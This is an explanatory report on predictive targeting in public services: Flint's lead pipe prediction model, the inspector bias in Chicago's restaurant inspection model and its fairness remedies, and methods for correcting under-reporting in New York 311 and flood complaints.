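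Finding 100 lead pipes takes about 143 digs at a hit rate of 70 percent (100 ÷ 0.70) and about 667 at 15 percent. At $2,500 for each full excavation that finds copper, the wasted digs cost about $108,000 at the higher rate and $1.4 million at the lower. But checking all 667 homes by hydrovac first would cost only about $167,000, if every check worked. A cheap inspection method can therefore offset much of the cost of using a poor list, though residents with lead pipes still wait longer.

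It is hard to tell how much of the 2016–2017 hit rate was due to the model. Abernethy and colleagues write that it guided the hydrovac inspections but had "less impact" on which homes got new lines, because those decisions were more political. But Route Fifty reports that McDaniel's team generally followed the predictions. Lead was also so common that people who knew the city could do well without a model for a while. The staff had found it at more than 90 percent of the homes in the first two batches, before the model had much data to learn from.

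The 2018 digs are better evidence, because AECOM chose the sites without the model. The model had predicted lead in 80 percent of digs in the Fifth Ward, an older area in the city's core. From January to August, contractors dug at only 163 addresses there, the fewest of any ward, and found lead at 156 of them, or 96 percent. In the Second Ward, on the outskirts, they checked 1,220 homes and found lead at 46, or 4 percent. AECOM did the most digging in the two wards where the model predicted the smallest share of lead pipes.

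### Why the city dropped the model

A bad handover is part of the explanation. AECOM was supposed to start in October 2017, when McDaniel's contract ended, but the city did not sign its $5 million contract until December 28, so the two teams never overlapped. Alan Wong, AECOM's project manager, said the firm had received only a "heat map" of the city. Schwartz said the researchers had offered a database with a score for every address. He stated in a court declaration that he had emailed Wong five times between January and May 2018 and received no answer. Schwartz had an interest in the model's reputation, and he and Abernethy later founded BlueConduit, a company based on this kind of prediction. Still, the ward figures support his complaint about where the crews were digging.

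Politics also affected where crews dug. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted work in every council ward, and according to Wong, the administration did not want to explain to any council member why a district had none. AECOM drew ten zones across the city and at first assigned contractors 600 addresses in each. In mid-2018, crews found bits of lead in lines that had looked like copper through the small hydrovac holes. Weaver replaced hydrovac digging with full excavations and told crews to dig at every house on selected blocks instead of skipping houses with low scores.

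Weaver said in Route Fifty that residents had complained, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." Wong doubted that people would accept being told to trust a computer model. The concern was reasonable in Flint, where officials had dismissed complaints about foul-smelling water during the crisis.

But the city could have met both demands without giving up the model. Crews could have worked in every ward and started with the highest-scoring homes in each. The city could also have promised to check every house eventually and used the scores to decide the order.

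### Finding lead first or checking every home

The dispute was partly about the program's objective. If the aim is to remove as much lead as possible per dollar, crews should start with the homes that have the highest scores and stop when further digs find too little lead to justify the cost. Homes with low scores then never get a verified answer. Giving every household a verified answer requires crews to check every line, so a ranked list affects only how long people with lead pipes have to wait.

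Suppose a city has 32,000 homes, 12,000 of them with lead lines, and its crews can dig at 8,000 homes a year. The table compares a program that follows a good ranking with one that digs in random order.

| Year | Lead lines found, highest scores first | Hit rate | Lead lines found, random order | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 | 80% | 3,000 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 50% | 3,000 | 37.5% |
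| 3 | 1,200 | 15% | 3,000 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 400 | 5% | 3,000 | 37.5% |

Both programs find all 12,000 lead lines in the same 32,000 digs, an overall hit rate of 37.5 percent. If crews work at a steady pace within each year, households with lead wait an average of about 1.1 years under the ranked program and 2 years under the random one. The ranked program reduces the total time that households live with a lead pipe by about 10,400 household-years.

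The ranked program's hit rate falls to 15 percent in the third year because crews have already replaced most of the lines that were easy to predict. A low hit rate can therefore mean either that a search is poorly targeted or that it is nearly finished. Telling which requires knowing how much lead was left and where.

Many hazardous lines remained in Flint after 2017. The City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* reports that by the end of the program, crews had excavated about 31,930 addresses. They had replaced 11,600 lines, cut and capped 1,380 more, and found copper at the remaining 18,950. Subtracting the work done through 2017 leaves about 23,000 addresses, of which 23 percent had hazardous lines, or 29 percent if all the capped lines were hazardous. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different tallies, but it suggests that crews picking addresses at random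 in 2018 would have found lead at a higher rate than the actual 15 percent.

Homes with low scores can still have lead pipes. If the city had skipped the Second Ward because only 4 percent of its homes had lead, the 46 households that crews found there in 2018 would have kept their lead pipes. Finding those pipes by full excavation would waste about $64,000 on unneeded digs for each one, compared with about $110 in the Fifth Ward. A more accurate model could lower the Second Ward figure, but someone would still have to decide how much the city should pay to find the last few lead pipes.

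### The court settlement and the end of the search

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, represented the local group Concerned Pastors for Social Action in a lawsuit over the city's water lines. The March 2017 settlement required the city to replace the lines at 18,000 homes by 2019. As the hit rate fell in 2018, the NRDC argued in court that Flint was failing to remove the lead as quickly as possible. The state, which reimbursed the contractors, said it would suspend payments because the city had stopped prioritizing homes where it expected to find lead.

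In February 2019 the parties asked the court to approve new terms, in which the city agreed to use Schwartz and Abernethy's model to find the remaining lead pipes, according to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*. Arthur Woodson, a resident, told the city council, "They should've been using the model" (Water Online, 2019). That April, Michigan Public (2019) reported that Schwartz welcomed the city's plan to check every line but wanted crews to start with the homes most likely to have hazardous ones. He estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 homes still had hazardous lines, and officials hoped to finish by the end of the year.

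Replacing the pipes took until 2026. Michigan's environment department (EGLE) announced in *Flint enters final phase of lead service line replacement* (2022) that 95 percent of the lead lines were gone and about 1,600 lines were left to excavate. The plaintiffs kept returning to court to make the city comply with the settlement, and Judge Lawson granted their requests in rulings such as *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fifth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement*.

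By then the main obstacle was access to the homes, which better predictions could not solve. In June 2025, residents of about 2,500 homes had refused an excavation or not responded, according to Michigan Public (2025). In July the city finished the work that the settlement required, but the settlement did not cover vacant homes and let owners refuse, according to Inside Climate News' *Flint Completes Required Lead Pipe Replacements*. State law required the removal of all lead lines, so crews kept digging and replaced roughly 500 more.

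Workers removed Flint's last known active lead line on July 31, 2026, according to EGLE's *ICYMI* (2026), which puts the cost of the effort at about $140 million. The same day, the city cut off water to the last property whose owner would not allow an inspection. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that it is unclear how many properties lost their water this way. Anyone who wants service restored at one of these properties will have to pay for the inspection and any new pipe.

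Flint's water has met federal and state lead standards since July 2016. In the first half of 2026, 90 percent of the test results the city used were at or below 3 parts per billion, against a federal limit of 15. Yet many residents remain highly skeptical that the water is safe, according to Michigan Public's *The decade long effort to replace Flint's lead service lines is complete* (2026). Weaver and Wong had defended digging everywhere partly because residents would not trust a model. Digging gave residents a firmer answer about their own pipes, but it has not fully restored their trust.

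### Federal rules and other water systems

Water utilities across the United States now face the same question Flint did. In October 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule requiring them to remove virtually all lead service lines. According to the Daily Herald, they have three years to prepare and then ten years to do the work, and some cities with a lot of lead have longer. Draft guidance by EPA (2026) sets November 1, 2027 as the deadline for a baseline inventory, in which a line counts as "unknown" if the utility has no reliable evidence of its material.

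The rule may not survive in its present form. The American Water Works Association, a trade group, has challenged it in federal court, arguing that the ten-year deadline is not feasible. The court heard the case on September 30, 2026, and the Trump administration defended the rule, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule Challenged by Water Utilities* (2026).

Federal officials have encouraged utilities to consider predictive models but have not endorsed a particular method. An EPA explainer (2025) describes how developers train and test these models, and the agency's final inventory guidance (EPA, 2026) has a section on artificial intelligence and statistical modeling. Environmental activists object that the guidance as a whole gives utilities work-arounds that could delay pipe replacement (Willson, 2026).

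At least 34 states have guidance that accepts statistical or predictive methods for reducing the number of unknown lines, according to *From Inventory to Action*, a Water Finance & Management article from a company that sells such work. For two clients, the Virginia towns of Blacksburg and Radford, the company used statistical analysis to support a claim that the whole system was free of lead. This use is riskier than Flint's because a utility that concludes it has no lead can stop looking. A household with a wrongly low score may then never get a visit, rather than just waiting longer for a crew as it would if the scores only determined where to dig first.

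As a partial safeguard, the federal rule requires utilities to check a subset of the lines they have listed as non-lead, unless the state grants a waiver (EPA, 2024). In one example in the August 2026 guidance, a water system with no known lead picks 20 percent of its lines at random and inspects each in two places.

Such a check is good at detecting widespread lead but can easily miss a few lines. If 10 of a system's 1,000 lines are lead, a random 20 percent sample misses all of them about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If only 5 are lead, it does so about a third of the time. Still, a random sample includes homes that nobody suspects of having lead lines, and Flint's first few hundred digs included hardly any of those.

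## Chicago's restaurant inspections: when the model learns the inspector

The labels from Chicago's restaurant inspections, unlike those from Flint's digs, depended heavily on which inspector visited. Some health inspectors cited a serious problem on about two visits in five and others on about one in forty, even at the same restaurants. The city trained a model on those citations, and the inspector's identity affected a restaurant's score more than the restaurant's own record did.

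Chicago has over 15,000 places that sell or serve food and about three dozen inspectors, or nearly 470 places per inspector (City of Chicago, *Food Inspection Forecasting*). City data scientists built the model with volunteers from the insurer Allstate and with Civic Consulting Alliance, a local group that pairs companies with city departments. In July 2015 the mayor's office announced that the health department was "now using the predictive model" to decide which high-risk places to visit first (City of Chicago, *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections*, 2015).

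### What the model predicted

The city published its code and training data so outsiders could check the work. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) were the first to do so, in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*. The training data covered 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. The label was whether the inspector cited at least one of 14 critical violations, which the food code defined as immediate health hazards. Inspectors cited at least one in 14.1 percent of the inspections. The label treats food kept at the wrong temperature the same as inadequate toilets. The analysts left out inspections that followed complaints, because residents may report some kinds of restaurants more readily than others.

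The model is a logistic regression, which is not machine learning in the narrow sense, but the city used it in the same way, to rank new cases by predicted outcome. Logistic regression works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The formula is

log(odds of a critical citation) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₆x₁₆,

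where the x's are 16 facts about the visit and the b's are coefficients estimated from the training data. Raising a fact by one unit multiplies the odds by e^b.

Ten of the 16 facts describe the place and its surroundings, including violations at the last inspection, the time since then, alcohol and tobacco licenses, the weather, and nearby burglaries and sanitation complaints. An alcohol license multiplies the odds by about 1.5, and a business license more than four years old lowers them by about 15 percent. The other six indicate which group of inspectors was involved.

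The department's director of food protection used the scores, along with expert knowledge and practical constraints, to write the inspectors' schedules. The scores affected only the order of routine visits, not how often a place was due for one.

### A test on visits that had already happened

The city tested the model without changing the inspectors' schedule. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 places in their usual order and cited critical violations at 258 of them. Analysts then used the model to score every place and reordered the visits on paper from highest score to lowest, keeping the number of visits per day the same. The first half of the reordered schedule included 178 of the 258 places with critical violations (69 percent), compared with 141 (55 percent) in the first half of the actual schedule. A perfect ranking would have put all 258 in the first 16 percent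 of visits.

The rearranged schedule reached places with violations 7.4 days earlier on average, with a standard deviation of 25 days. For 258 places, the standard error is about 1.6 days, so the average gain was probably not luck. But the effect varied widely from place to place. If the shifts roughly followed a bell curve, about 38 percent of the places with violations would have been inspected later than they actually were.

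The test assumed what Kannan and colleagues call time invariance, meaning that a restaurant cited on October 20 would have received the same citation if inspected on September 3. That is plausible for a missing sink but much less so for a refrigerator that fails on a hot afternoon. Problems with food temperature and storage facilities make up more than half of all critical citations in the city's records, and both appear to be more common in summer. To check whether inspectors were simply visiting different restaurants when it was hot, Kannan and colleagues compared 8,783 inspections within the 51 most common chains and found the same link with temperature. By their description, the score also includes the high temperature on the day of the inspection, although the schedule is supposed to determine that day.

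### How the inspector came to dominate the score

A bigger problem was that the simulation also kept each visit's original inspector. To protect inspectors' privacy, the city had put those with similar citation rates into six groups named after its train lines. The last column of the table shows how much each group raises the odds compared with the most lenient one, calculated from the published coefficients.

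| Inspector group | Inspections in the training data | Share with a critical citation | Effect on the odds, relative to brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 17.5 times |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 9.5 times |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 4.5 times |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | 2.9 times |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | 1.8 times |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | 1 |

By comparison, a critical violation at the last inspection multiplies the odds of a citation by only about 1.5. (A later paper has the coefficients for past critical and past serious violations swapped, which would make the figure about 1.35.) If a restaurant has a 3 percent chance of a citation from a brown-group inspector, a past critical violation raises that chance to about 4.5 percent, while having a purple-group inspector instead raises it to about 35 percent.

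A brown-group restaurant might have four warning signs: critical violations at its last inspection, serious violations at the same inspection, alcohol sales and tobacco sales. The model still gives an otherwise similar purple-group restaurant with none of these 4.7 times the odds of a critical violation. In the two-month test, the model put all 99 of the purple group's places among the first 234 visits. Inspectors had cited critical violations at 43 of them.

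Accounts differ on which inspector the score is based on. Kannan and colleagues describe the group that *last* visited the restaurant, while the City of Chicago lists "Inspector assigned" among its predictors, and *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes the group making the visit being predicted. The test results fit the second description better, because the 43 citations at 99 purple places match the purple group's own citation rate. That share would probably have been lower if inspectors from other groups had made many of those visits. Under the first description, a restaurant gets a bad score because of a strict inspector it didn't choose. But if the second is right, the score partly predicts the coming inspector's strictness, which makes the city's test look better than it should.

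Suppose a strict and a lenient inspector each visit 100 equally clean restaurants. The strict one cites 40 and the lenient one cites 2. A model that uses only the inspector's identity would put all the strict inspector's visits first, so the first half of the schedule would contain 40 of the 42 citations, or 95 percent. That beats Chicago's 69 percent, yet the ranking contains no information about the restaurants. The schedule would also be unworkable, because the strict inspector would have to make all 100 visits while the lenient one waited.

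The purple group may have had worse restaurants. Kannan and colleagues could not rule this out, though they cite research in Tennessee that found large differences among 190 inspectors. Singh and colleagues had better evidence, because most establishments had received visits from more than one group. In the appendix to a longer 2021 version of the paper, they looked only at those shared restaurants. The purple group cited critical violations on 40.2 percent of visits and the brown group on 2.5 percent, almost the same as their overall rates. Purple inspectors also cited restaurants that brown inspectors had just passed much more often than the reverse. The city did not assign inspectors at random, but it is hard to see how differences between restaurants could produce that pattern.

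An inspector with a low citation rate may still be finding problems. Singh and colleagues point out that inspectors may choose to teach the staff and help fix a problem on the spot instead of writing it up. Such an inspector might make food just as safe as a strict one does while recording almost no violations for the model to learn from. In the training data, the brown group of inspectors issued about 45 critical citations in 1,878 inspections, while the purple group issued about 477 in 1,174. Some restaurants with a clean report from a brown inspector probably deserve more scrutiny than many that a purple inspector cited.

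### Which parts of the city would wait longer

Inspectors worked in different parts of the city, so favoring some inspectors also favored the neighborhoods where they worked. About 98 percent of the purple group's inspections were in the central, North and Far North areas, and none were in the Northwest or Southwest. The brown group made about 80 percent of its visits in the Northwest, West, Southwest and Far Southwest.

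Singh and colleagues repeated the city's simulation over 16 separate 60-day periods and measured how long it took to find critical violations in each of Chicago's nine regions. With the inspectors' original order, the time in every region was close to the citywide average. With the model's order, it was shorter than average in four regions and longer in five, including two where it was at least 10 days longer. The North and Far North gained the most.

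Much of the gain in the favored regions came from moving all their inspections earlier, including those that found nothing. If the city had followed the ranking exactly, people eating in the slower regions would have been exposed for longer to the violations inspectors eventually found. These results come from a simulation, though, and the director's real schedules may have been more even.

The researchers expected the regional gaps to produce racial gaps because Chicago is so segregated, but they found only small differences by race or income and treated this as a null result. They assumed that a restaurant's customers live nearby, which is a poor assumption for a downtown lunch counter. Their regions may also have been too large to capture segregation. So the result is only weak evidence that the model treated racial and income groups fairly.

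### Retraining the model or changing the schedule

One remedy is to delete the inspector groups and retrain the model, roughly as Kannan and colleagues recommended. Singh and colleagues found that this reduced the gaps between inspector groups but didn't clearly reduce those between regions. Some of the remaining inputs, such as local sanitation complaints, probably vary with where particular inspectors work, so they can partly substitute for the deleted variable.

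A second version added a constraint on how closely the model's predictions could vary with the inspector group. It worked better: the brown group's detection times moved to the average, and the four western regions improved considerably, while the North and Far North became slightly slower than average. A third method, which required sorting the inspectors into two camps, strict and lenient, did worse at evening out the groups, perhaps because it could still favor the purple group over the orange one in the same camp. A fourth, designed to protect groups that nobody has specified in advance, performed about as well as the constraint. Substantial regional gaps remained in all four versions.

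The researchers then kept the model unchanged but varied how the city would use it. One option was to train with the inspector groups but set them to zero when scoring restaurants. This removed the direct effect of a strict inspector, but the purple group's restaurants were still scheduled earliest and the brown group's latest.

The other option was to assign each inspector a list of restaurants first and use the scores only to order that list. The data identified inspectors only by group, so the simulation sorted visits within each group. The gap between the purple and brown groups became negligible, and the gap between the North and Northwest closed. In the two-inspector example above, this method would put about half the citations in the first half of the schedule, correctly showing that the ranking contained no information about the restaurants. It also keeps each inspector's daily workload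 the same, though it doesn't account for travel time.

These gains in fairness slowed the discovery of violations. The city's ranking found violations fastest but treated inspector groups least equally, while the original order was the fairest and slowest. The two scheduling changes offered the best compromises between regions, and the retrained models generally did worse on one measure and no better on the other.

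But Singh and colleagues measured speed in days until a citation, and the model gained some of that speed by scheduling strict inspectors' visits earlier. Giving up that part of the gain may not make anyone less safe. Ordering each inspector's list separately is also harder when an inspector almost never cites anything, because that inspector's record provides little evidence about which restaurants should come first.

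### Whether food became safer after 2015

The city's simulation showed what might have happened in 2014. Measuring the model's effect after the launch was harder, because nobody knew when inspectors would have visited each restaurant without it. Kannan and colleagues used records of 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 prompted by complaints to compare the years before and after January 2015, when, by their account, the department began using the model.

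They reasoned that if the model helped inspectors catch problems sooner, customers would have fewer problems to complain about, and the hit rate of complaint inspections should stay level or fall. It rose instead, along with the rate for routine inspections. Restaurants opening and closing or stricter inspectors could explain the rise, and health department staff said they had changed the inspection program after feedback from the state. With so much else changing and no comparison group, the figures can't show whether the model helped.

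Even a higher hit rate would not have been clear evidence of success. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* notes of the pilot that if the same inspectors visit the same restaurants in a different order, they should find about the same number of violations, only sooner. Over several years, a successful program should lower the hit rate because restaurants would learn to keep food at the right temperature, and a department that judged itself by hits would count that improvement as a decline.

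Hit rates are also a poor way to compare programs. Chicago tried a system called FINDER, which used Google search and location data to flag restaurants whose visitors might have fallen ill. From November 2016 to March 2017, its hit rate was 52.3 percent, compared with 22.7 percent for routine inspections. But FINDER led to only 132 inspections and about 69 hits, while 9,495 routine inspections produced about 2,155 hits. FINDER also depends on people falling ill first, which routine inspections are supposed to prevent.

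Even a perfect count of violations would be a proxy for illness, and it is uncertain how good a proxy. Singh and colleagues cite a Seattle-area study in which restaurants with worse inspection scores were more likely to have outbreaks, and a Miami-Dade County study that found no correlation.

Kannan and colleagues saw little risk that the model would keep sending inspectors back to the same places, since every restaurant would eventually get its visit, but in practice many did not. According to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Follow-Up Report on CDPH Food Establishment Inspection Audit*, the department made the required number of routine visits to only 43.9 percent of high-risk places (a class that includes restaurants), 80.1 percent of medium-risk places and 24.8 percent of low-risk ones. The office's original report, *Audit of Chicago Department of Public Health Food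 Establishment Inspections* (2016), describes a seriously understaffed department that could not say when, if ever, it had last met the standard.

When a department can't finish its list, a restaurant near the bottom may not be inspected at all, so changing the order of inspections can also change how many a restaurant receives. The auditors did not examine whether the model's ranking affected which restaurants were missed.

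### When inspectors set the order themselves

Chicago's inspectors did not see the scores, but they might have guessed that a restaurant early in the schedule was high-risk and inspected it more strictly, making the prediction partly self-fulfilling. In the Boston trial, inspectors could choose from their lists and often skipped the restaurants selected by the algorithms.

Inspectors may have had good reasons for departing from the algorithms' lists, and Kim and colleagues tested several in a 2022 draft of the Boston study. Inspectors' most common explanation afterwards was that the lists ignored distance, but there was often an unvisited restaurant on the lists closer than the one an inspector went to next. The inspectors' own picks had gone 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 and 153 days for the two algorithms' picks, a difference that could be due to chance. The inspectors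 also did not find more of the most serious violations or favor more popular restaurants.

Dislike of computers is an unlikely explanation, because the department never told inspectors that an algorithm had made the suggestions. Kim and colleagues suspect that inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb, for example that older businesses and seafood restaurants are dirtier. The restaurants that inspectors ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' picks. Chicago's model, by contrast, gives older businesses slightly lower odds. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that the evidence for the rules-of-thumb explanation is only suggestive.

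But the inspectors' skepticism may have been reasonable. Boston's algorithms also learned from past citations, and Kim and colleagues warn that differences in inspectors' strictness could distort such records. Boston moved its inspectors to a new ward every two years, which probably mixed the records of strict and lenient inspectors more than in Chicago but would not remove the problem. If some restaurants ranked highly because a strict inspector used to cover them, an experienced colleague might be right to skip them.

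Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years, then returned to a system based on complaints and required visits. In another, unnamed department, 39 percent of the 36 inspectors never used the recommendations they received. In Chicago, the power to override the scores lay with the director who wrote the schedules, and Kannan and colleagues do not report how often the director used it.

### Whether Chicago still uses the model

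It is unclear whether Chicago still uses the model. The 2015 announcement is firm evidence that the department adopted it, and Kannan and colleagues still described it as existing policy in October 2019. No later official statement has surfaced that confirms its use or announces its end.

The published version may be out of date. In July 2018 Chicago adopted a new food code that changed how it classifies violations, so the label "at least one critical violation cited" no longer matched what inspectors were recording. Kannan and colleagues suggested translating the old categories into the new ones, because a single year of new results was too little to train on. The city last updated the model's public code on April 15, 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The department may have retrained a private version since then, or the director may have gone back to writing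 schedules without the model.

The new code may at least have improved the labels. Inspectors now have to mark each item as in or out of compliance, which Kannan and colleagues expected would make inspection reports more consistent.

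## New York's 311 complaints: measuring what residents do not report

Chicago's analysts could leave complaints out of their restaurant model, but cities often have little information about potholes, fallen branches and cold apartments except what residents report. Many of those reports come through 311, a telephone number for non-emergency problems. Baltimore introduced it in 1996, according to *Civic Technologies* (2020), and cities later added websites and apps. *Bias in smart city governance* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2020) counts more than one hundred North American cities with such systems.

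In a Boston study that Kontokosta and Hong cite, more than 80 percent of users reported problems within 150 meters of where they lived. Whether a pothole gets reported therefore depends on who lives near it, including whether they trust the city to respond and what they are used to. Someone who has lived with rats for years may be less likely to call than someone who has just seen one for the first time.

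Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 potholes a month, and residents report 80 in one and 20 in the other. A model trained on the label "pothole reported" will predict four times as many potholes in the first neighborhood. If the city allocates repairs in proportion to these predictions, the first neighborhood will also get four times as many repairs. Testing the model against complaints won't reveal the problem, because it may predict complaints very well. The disparity comes from *under-reporting*, which here means that residents of some areas report the same problem less often or later than residents of others.

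### Few problems or few reports

A city that receives 20 pothole reports from a neighborhood can't tell whether the neighborhood has 100 potholes and residents reported a fifth of them, or 25 potholes and they reported four fifths. The count is the product of two unknowns, the number of potholes and the share reported, and collecting ten more years of counts doesn't separate them. Researchers used to either assume that problems were equally common everywhere or find a separate measure of need for each kind of problem.

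Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found another way, using duplicate reports. Bhandaram worked at New York's Parks Department, which looks after the city's street trees. Several people may report the same fallen branch, and the department links their reports when it inspects the site. The first report shows that the branch is there. The researchers then count how many more reports arrive before the city inspects or works on it, up to a limit of 100 days. Added up over many incidents, this gives a reporting rate:

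r = further reports ÷ days of observation.

If reports arrive independently at a constant average rate of r per day, the rate is the same before and after the first report, and the expected wait for the first report is 1/r days.

For example, 20 fallen branches in one neighborhood might each stay on the ground for 10 days after the first report, which makes 200 days of observation. If residents send 40 further reports in that time, the reporting rate r is 0.2 per day for each branch, and the expected wait for a first report is 5 days. If residents of a second neighborhood send only 10 further reports over the same 200 days, r is 0.05 and the expected wait is 20 days. The city never learns when any of the branches fell, but it can estimate that the second neighborhood takes 15 days longer on average to report one.

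Slow reporting also means that more problems never reach the city. The chance that nobody reports a branch within t days is e^(−rt). If a neighbor drags the branch away after 10 days, the chance that it was never reported is about 14 percent at the higher rate and 61 percent at the lower one.

Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate remains valid as long as the end of the observation period depends only on reports that have already arrived. The period can end when the city responds, even though the city may respond faster to incidents with many reports. A period that always ended just before the second report would violate the condition, and the count would always be zero.

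### How much reporting differs

The New York data covered 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, which the researchers reduced to 81,638 separate incidents. Their regression let the reporting rate vary with location and also with the kind of problem, the tree's condition and a forester's risk rating. Otherwise a neighborhood could look slow to report just because its problems were minor.

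Residents of Queens took about twice as long to report problems as residents of Manhattan. For a serious hazard, the estimated reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For illegal damage to a tree, it was about 16 and 31 days, and for roots damaging a sewer or sidewalk, 111 and 221. The gap was wider between individual census tracts, with reporting rates in downtown Manhattan about three times those in Queens.

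Residents reported faster in tracts with higher population density, higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents, but each association was small. For example, a one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of the population was associated with a reporting rate about 6 percent higher. Reporting was also slightly faster in tracts with more Hispanic residents, and the poverty rate had no clear association with reporting speed. A city that estimated a tract's reporting rate from its income or racial makeup alone would often be wrong.

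Counting incidents per tree would also be the wrong way to estimate how readily residents report problems. Tracts with more reported incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower estimated reporting rates, so many of the places that appear to complain a lot may have more problems.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 949,352 requests to Chicago's transportation and water departments. Residents again reported urgent problems faster, especially open fire hydrants, and reporting rates again varied a good deal between neighborhoods. Density and the Black share of the population were associated with reporting rates in the same direction as in New York, but some other characteristics were not, so a correction fitted in one city shouldn't be applied to another.

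The method depends on people reporting independently, which is plausible for a branch on a public street but not for bed bugs or a broken boiler, where the few people who know about the problem are likely to talk to each other. It also requires a city to track duplicate reports, which New York did only for requests it had inspected, 63 percent of the total. Repeat calls from the same person would inflate the rate, but the researchers could remove many of these calls using anonymized caller details from the department.

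Most incidents had no duplicate reports, which complicates the analysis. To account for this, the regression estimates that 66 percent of incidents could never attract a second report, perhaps because they were personal requests or because an official had marked the site. The published waits use the reporting rate for the remaining third. If some of the 66 percent were just in places where few people pass, the true waits there are longer than published.

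Tropical Storm Isaias, which struck on August 4, 2020, provided a good test of the predicted reporting delays. The department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Most of the damage happened within a few hours, so the researchers knew roughly how long each report had taken. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the correlation between the groups' average predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For individual incidents, it was only 0.20. The estimates are accurate enough to compare neighborhoods or kinds of problem, but not to determine when a particular branch fell.

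### Inferring floods from neighboring tracts

A city cannot find unreported problems from a reporting rate alone. In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) tried to locate unreported street flooding after Hurricane Ida in 2021. A tract with no reports probably flooded if residents of all the neighboring tracts reported floods.

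In the model, each tract is either flooded or dry, and adjacent tracts tend to be in the same state. With the strength of association estimated for Ida, each neighbor that is flooded instead of dry multiplies a tract's odds of flooding by about 1.8. Only flooded tracts can produce reports, and each does so with some probability.

Suppose two tracts each have a 50 percent chance of having flooded, based on their neighbors, and neither has reported anything. In the first, residents report 80 percent of floods, so the lack of reports is reassuring. The chance that it flooded is (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17 percent. In the second, residents report only 20 percent of floods, and the same calculation gives 44 percent. If the city has one inspector, it should send them to the second tract first.

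About four hours into the storm, residents had reported flooding in 177 of 2,221 tracts. The researchers fitted one version of the model with a single reporting rate for the whole city and another in which the rate varied with population, income, education, race, age and home ownership. They also tried two simpler spatial methods that did not model reporting. They then imagined an agency inspecting the 100 tracts with the highest estimated chance of flooding among those with no reports.

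The single-rate version tended to leave out tracts with many non-white residents and many people without a high school diploma. When the reporting rate could vary, these groups' shares of the people served moved closer to their shares of the population in all unreported tracts. The same happened for renters and people below the poverty line. The result held for lists of other lengths, except very short ones.

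This shows that the correction changes who gets inspected, but not that the new list contains more floods. A list drawn at random would also match the population, and one of the simpler methods matched it well despite being much worse at predicting later reports.

Agostini and colleagues tested the models on reports that arrived over the following days. The single-rate and varying-rate versions both ranked a tract that later reported a flood above one that did not about 68 percent of the time, compared with 63 and 65 percent for the simpler methods. Letting the reporting rate vary made no clear difference to this measure. This is only weak evidence against varying the rate, because later reports are also incomplete, and the test counts a flooded tract as dry if nobody there reports the flood. In simulated data where reporting rates varied and the researchers knew which tracts had flooded,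 the varying-rate version ranked tracts correctly 64 percent of the time and the single-rate version 52 percent.

The weakest point is the assumption that income and race affect reporting but not flooding. The model gives every tract the same starting chance of a flood, even low-lying ones. If wealthier tracts in part of the city flood more often, the model would overestimate their residents' willingness to report. The researchers noticed a similar error with density. The model estimated lower reporting in crowded tracts, probably because it did not account for larger tracts having more land to flood.

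### Checking complaints against an outside measure

Another approach, used by Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, is to measure conditions without relying on complaints. They studied heat and hot water in about 140,000 New York apartment buildings, training a model on past violations and each building's age, value, boiler and ownership to predict which buildings would have problems. They compared the predictions for the winter of 2016–2017 with tenants' complaints. In 13.8 percent of buildings, the model predicted a violation but nobody complained, and in 5.4 percent, tenants complained although the model predicted no violation. Buildings in the first group were in areas with lower rents and incomes, higher unemployment and more people with limited English.

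The 13.8 percent figure is probably too high. Only 5.14 percent of the buildings had received a heating violation over the previous three winters, so the model flagged far more buildings than inspectors had cited. Many of the "under-reporting" buildings may have had working heat. The labels may also miss buildings with heating problems. If inspectors mostly wrote violations after tenants complained, buildings where tenants never call would look safe in the training data.

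Kansas City had a better benchmark for complaints because its public works staff inspect the pavement on every street segment and score it from 0 to 100. Kontokosta and Hong used the scores for 29,884 segments to calculate how many complaints to expect from each neighborhood from 2014 to 2017, given the condition and length of its streets and the number of properties along them. Under their formula, a neighborhood with a score of 48 is expected to make about 1.6 times as many complaints per property and mile as one with a score of 68 ((100 − 48) ÷ (100 − 68)).

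Those are also the average scores of the neighborhoods that complained less and more than expected, although one of the paper's tables gives 43 instead of 48. The neighborhoods that complained less had a median income of $35,626 and were 55 percent Black, compared with $76,768 and 11 percent for those that complained more. In a city survey, residents of the neighborhoods that complained less were also less satisfied with street maintenance, so their fewer complaints did not mean they were content.

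But these residents did report some problems, mainly public safety issues and particularly the condition of properties. These complaints became less common as income rose. A single correction factor for each neighborhood would therefore be a mistake, because the same people may under-report potholes but readily report a dangerous building.

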